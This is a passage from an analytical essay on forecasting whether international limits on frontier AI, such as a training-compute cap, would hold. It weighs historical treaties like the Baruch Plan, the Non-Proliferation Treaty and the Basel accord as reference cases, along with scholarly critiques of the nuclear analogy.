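Just telling a language model to use analogies seems to do little to improve its forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on 100 questions with four models from 2024. Asking for a base rate first improved the Brier score by 0.011, from a typical score of a little over 0.2. Asking for several reference classes improved it by 0.004, and asking for analogies by 0.002. None of these gains was statistically significant, and current models may respond differently.

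The experiments support looking at several past cases before forecasting, but give much weaker support for weighting those cases by similarity when there are only a few.

### Negotiations that left no regime

All ten limits took effect, so the sample leaves out every negotiation that failed. The most important omission is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. It drew on that year's Acheson-Lilienthal Report. According to excerpts in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, the report called for a United Nations authority that would own all mining and production of the raw materials for bombs and inspect nuclear plants inside member states. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

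The Baruch Plan addressed a problem much like AI's. It would score 0.5 on dual use and 0 on private firms, the same as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would score 1 on distributional stakes, verifiability and pace. Before satellites, nobody could find hidden Soviet sites from outside, and a rule written in 1936 would not have accounted for nuclear fission, discovered in 1938. These scores put the plan at a distance of 1.5 from frontier AI, the same as the Basel accord and closer than any security regime except the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would also be the only case to combine rapid change with high distributional stakes, as frontier AI does.

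The Baruch Plan still belongs in the separate estimate of whether states will agree on a limit, not in the ten-year forecast. But its absence from the ten regimes helps explain why they offer so little evidence about problems like AI's, since the hardest problems seldom produce a regime at all. This could raise or lower the forecast. An AI limit that took effect would have got past the stage at which the Baruch Plan failed, perhaps because the two governments had come to trust each other more than the scores imply.

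Selection also affects the regimes that did take effect, because researchers write more about famous treaties than about forgotten ones. A longer list might include the INF Treaty, which was still holding after ten years, and the London Naval Treaty of 1930, whose main limits expired in 1936. Adding three failed regimes at a distance of 2 would lower the forecast for frontier AI from 73% to 56%, while adding three successful ones would raise it to 79%. A forecaster with time to improve only one part of the method should look for more cases rather than refine the scores.

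### Picking the comparison that suits

Officials often reason from analogies, but they seldom use many at once. Green and Armstrong cite Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), which concluded that most of the early decisions in the Vietnam War rested on forecasts drawn from analogies. Korea, where American troops had saved the South, suggested that intervention could work. George Ball, a senior official who opposed escalation, pointed instead to the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Both comparisons were relevant, but they led to different policies.

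Green and Armstrong suspect that people stop looking once they find an analogy that supports their view. When American regulators approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, they relied on only one analogy, the record of the British port of Milford Haven. Critics pointed out that the port had not been operating long enough to prove it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

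A formal procedure does not remove this danger. Green and Armstrong later collected 26 analogies to "alarm" over global warming. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, Gelman (2013) checked the two he knew well. One was the warning that radon gas in homes causes lung cancer. Green and Armstrong had coded it as wrong in direction, as if radon protected people, and had coded the resulting policies as harmful. Gelman disputed both codings. One of his readers noticed that none of the 26 warnings was coded as accurate.

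The choice of features leaves similar room for bias. Comparing open-weight AI with the ten regimes only on verifiability and private firms gives a forecast of 46%, while using only pace and distributional stakes gives 69%. Either pair would sound reasonable in a briefing, so forecasters should write down the features, the cases and λ before calculating anything, and invite someone who expects a different answer to propose changes. Courtney and colleagues likewise recommend collecting a sample of cases to avoid fixating on the one that supports a favoured plan.

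### Whether AI is too general to compare

Some critics think the whole exercise starts from a mistake, because AI is not one technology with one purpose. In an article for AI Frontiers, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Horowitz and Kahn list three ways in which it differs from nuclear technology:

- AI has uses across the whole economy, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology, politically, is the bomb.
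- No AI input is as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium. A few companies dominate advanced chips, but smugglers have moved chips to China, rivals may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.
- A state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old one changes its position in the world. The value of AI rises gradually with performance.

They would rather learn from bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration.

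Their argument is persuasive against using the nuclear regime as the only model, but it is less damaging to a weighted set, in which the Non-Proliferation Treaty gets about 10% of the weight for frontier AI. The forecast also concerns one limit, such as a cap on training, rather than everything people do with AI. The dual-use score already reflects AI's generality. Most standards bodies, like the Internet's, do not ask states to give up an advantage.

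The point about gradual value is harder to answer, because no feature captures it. If a little more computing brings a little more advantage, small violations are worth making and easy to excuse. Paul Scharre argues, in an excerpt collected by AI Safety Fundamentals, that simple bans hold better than rules of degree. The European powers kept to "no gas" against one another in the Second World War, while their attempts to spare civilians from bombing failed. A cap on computing power is a rule of degree. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons. The limit would then be clearer, but the reward for breaking it would be much larger.

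### Leaders, power and the times

Historians and diplomats may object that agreements depend more on who holds power, and when, than on the structure of the problem. Scharre thinks arms control was easier when there were only two great powers, and that fear of retaliation restrains states more than treaties do. Japan used chemical weapons against China, which had none, but not against enemies that could retaliate with their own. The analyst Benjamin Boudreaux argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, which they were not yet when the Baruch Plan failed.

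The ten regimes give this objection some support. States kept six of the seven limits that took effect before 1990, but only one of the three that took effect later. If era were unrelated to success, a split at least this unfavorable to the later regimes would occur about 18% of the time. Era is also easy to pick as an explanation after seeing the results. Even so, it separates these cases better than the five features do, and a forecaster who believes in it should give an AI limit less than a 73% chance of success.

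Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, challenges the idea that a problem's structure exists before the politics. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she argues that states negotiated the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear work rather than finding it in the technology, and that most proliferation crises were disputes about where it lay. If so, some scores for older regimes describe the result of bargaining. But scoring the Non-Proliferation Treaty at 1 instead of 0.5 on dual use would raise the frontier forecast by less than a point.

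A forecast made today cannot include leaders as a feature, because nobody knows who will govern the United States or China eight years after a limit takes effect. Leaders' influence is a reason to widen the range around the estimate, especially since the statistical models of environmental regimes missed every decline. Once a limit is in force, a forecaster should update on elections and crises as they happen and rely less on the original scores.

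### Borrowing a design or a success rate

People who compare AI to nuclear technology often do so for purposes other than forecasting. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, covering early attempts to control a new technology, strategy between rivals, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Hatz found that many use the comparison in ways that don't require the two technologies to be closely alike. Some authors borrow concepts such as deterrence. Others look for mistakes to avoid, such as proposals that would lock in one country's lead, or cite the Baruch Plan to show that governments once took radical ideas seriously.

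The works disagree most about institutions and verification. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most analyses stress that software is harder to track than uranium, that companies lead the field, and that the IAEA itself has struggled to enforce its rules. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful, arguing that if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods early, they could reduce the problem to one the nuclear powers have already handled. Scholars also differ over secrecy. Katja Grace found that the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success, while Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that secrecy would provide little extra time for work on AI safety.

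Hatz argues that differences between nuclear technology and AI can make the comparison more useful, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI teaches us something. That is true for someone designing an institution, who can take one mechanism from the IAEA, another from civil aviation, and discard the rest. But someone estimating the chance that a limit will hold relies on a success rate drawn from whole cases, and each difference between those cases and AI makes that rate less reliable.

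The same precedent can therefore be valuable for one purpose and nearly useless for the other. The Baruch Plan offers ideas for an international authority but has no ten-year outcome. The Basel accord has an outcome and 13% of the weight for frontier AI, yet few people would model an AI inspectorate on bank supervision. It is a mistake to combine the two kinds of borrowing without noticing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's success already reflects its inspections, so a forecaster who counts that success and then raises the estimate because an AI agreement would copy the inspections has used the same evidence twice.
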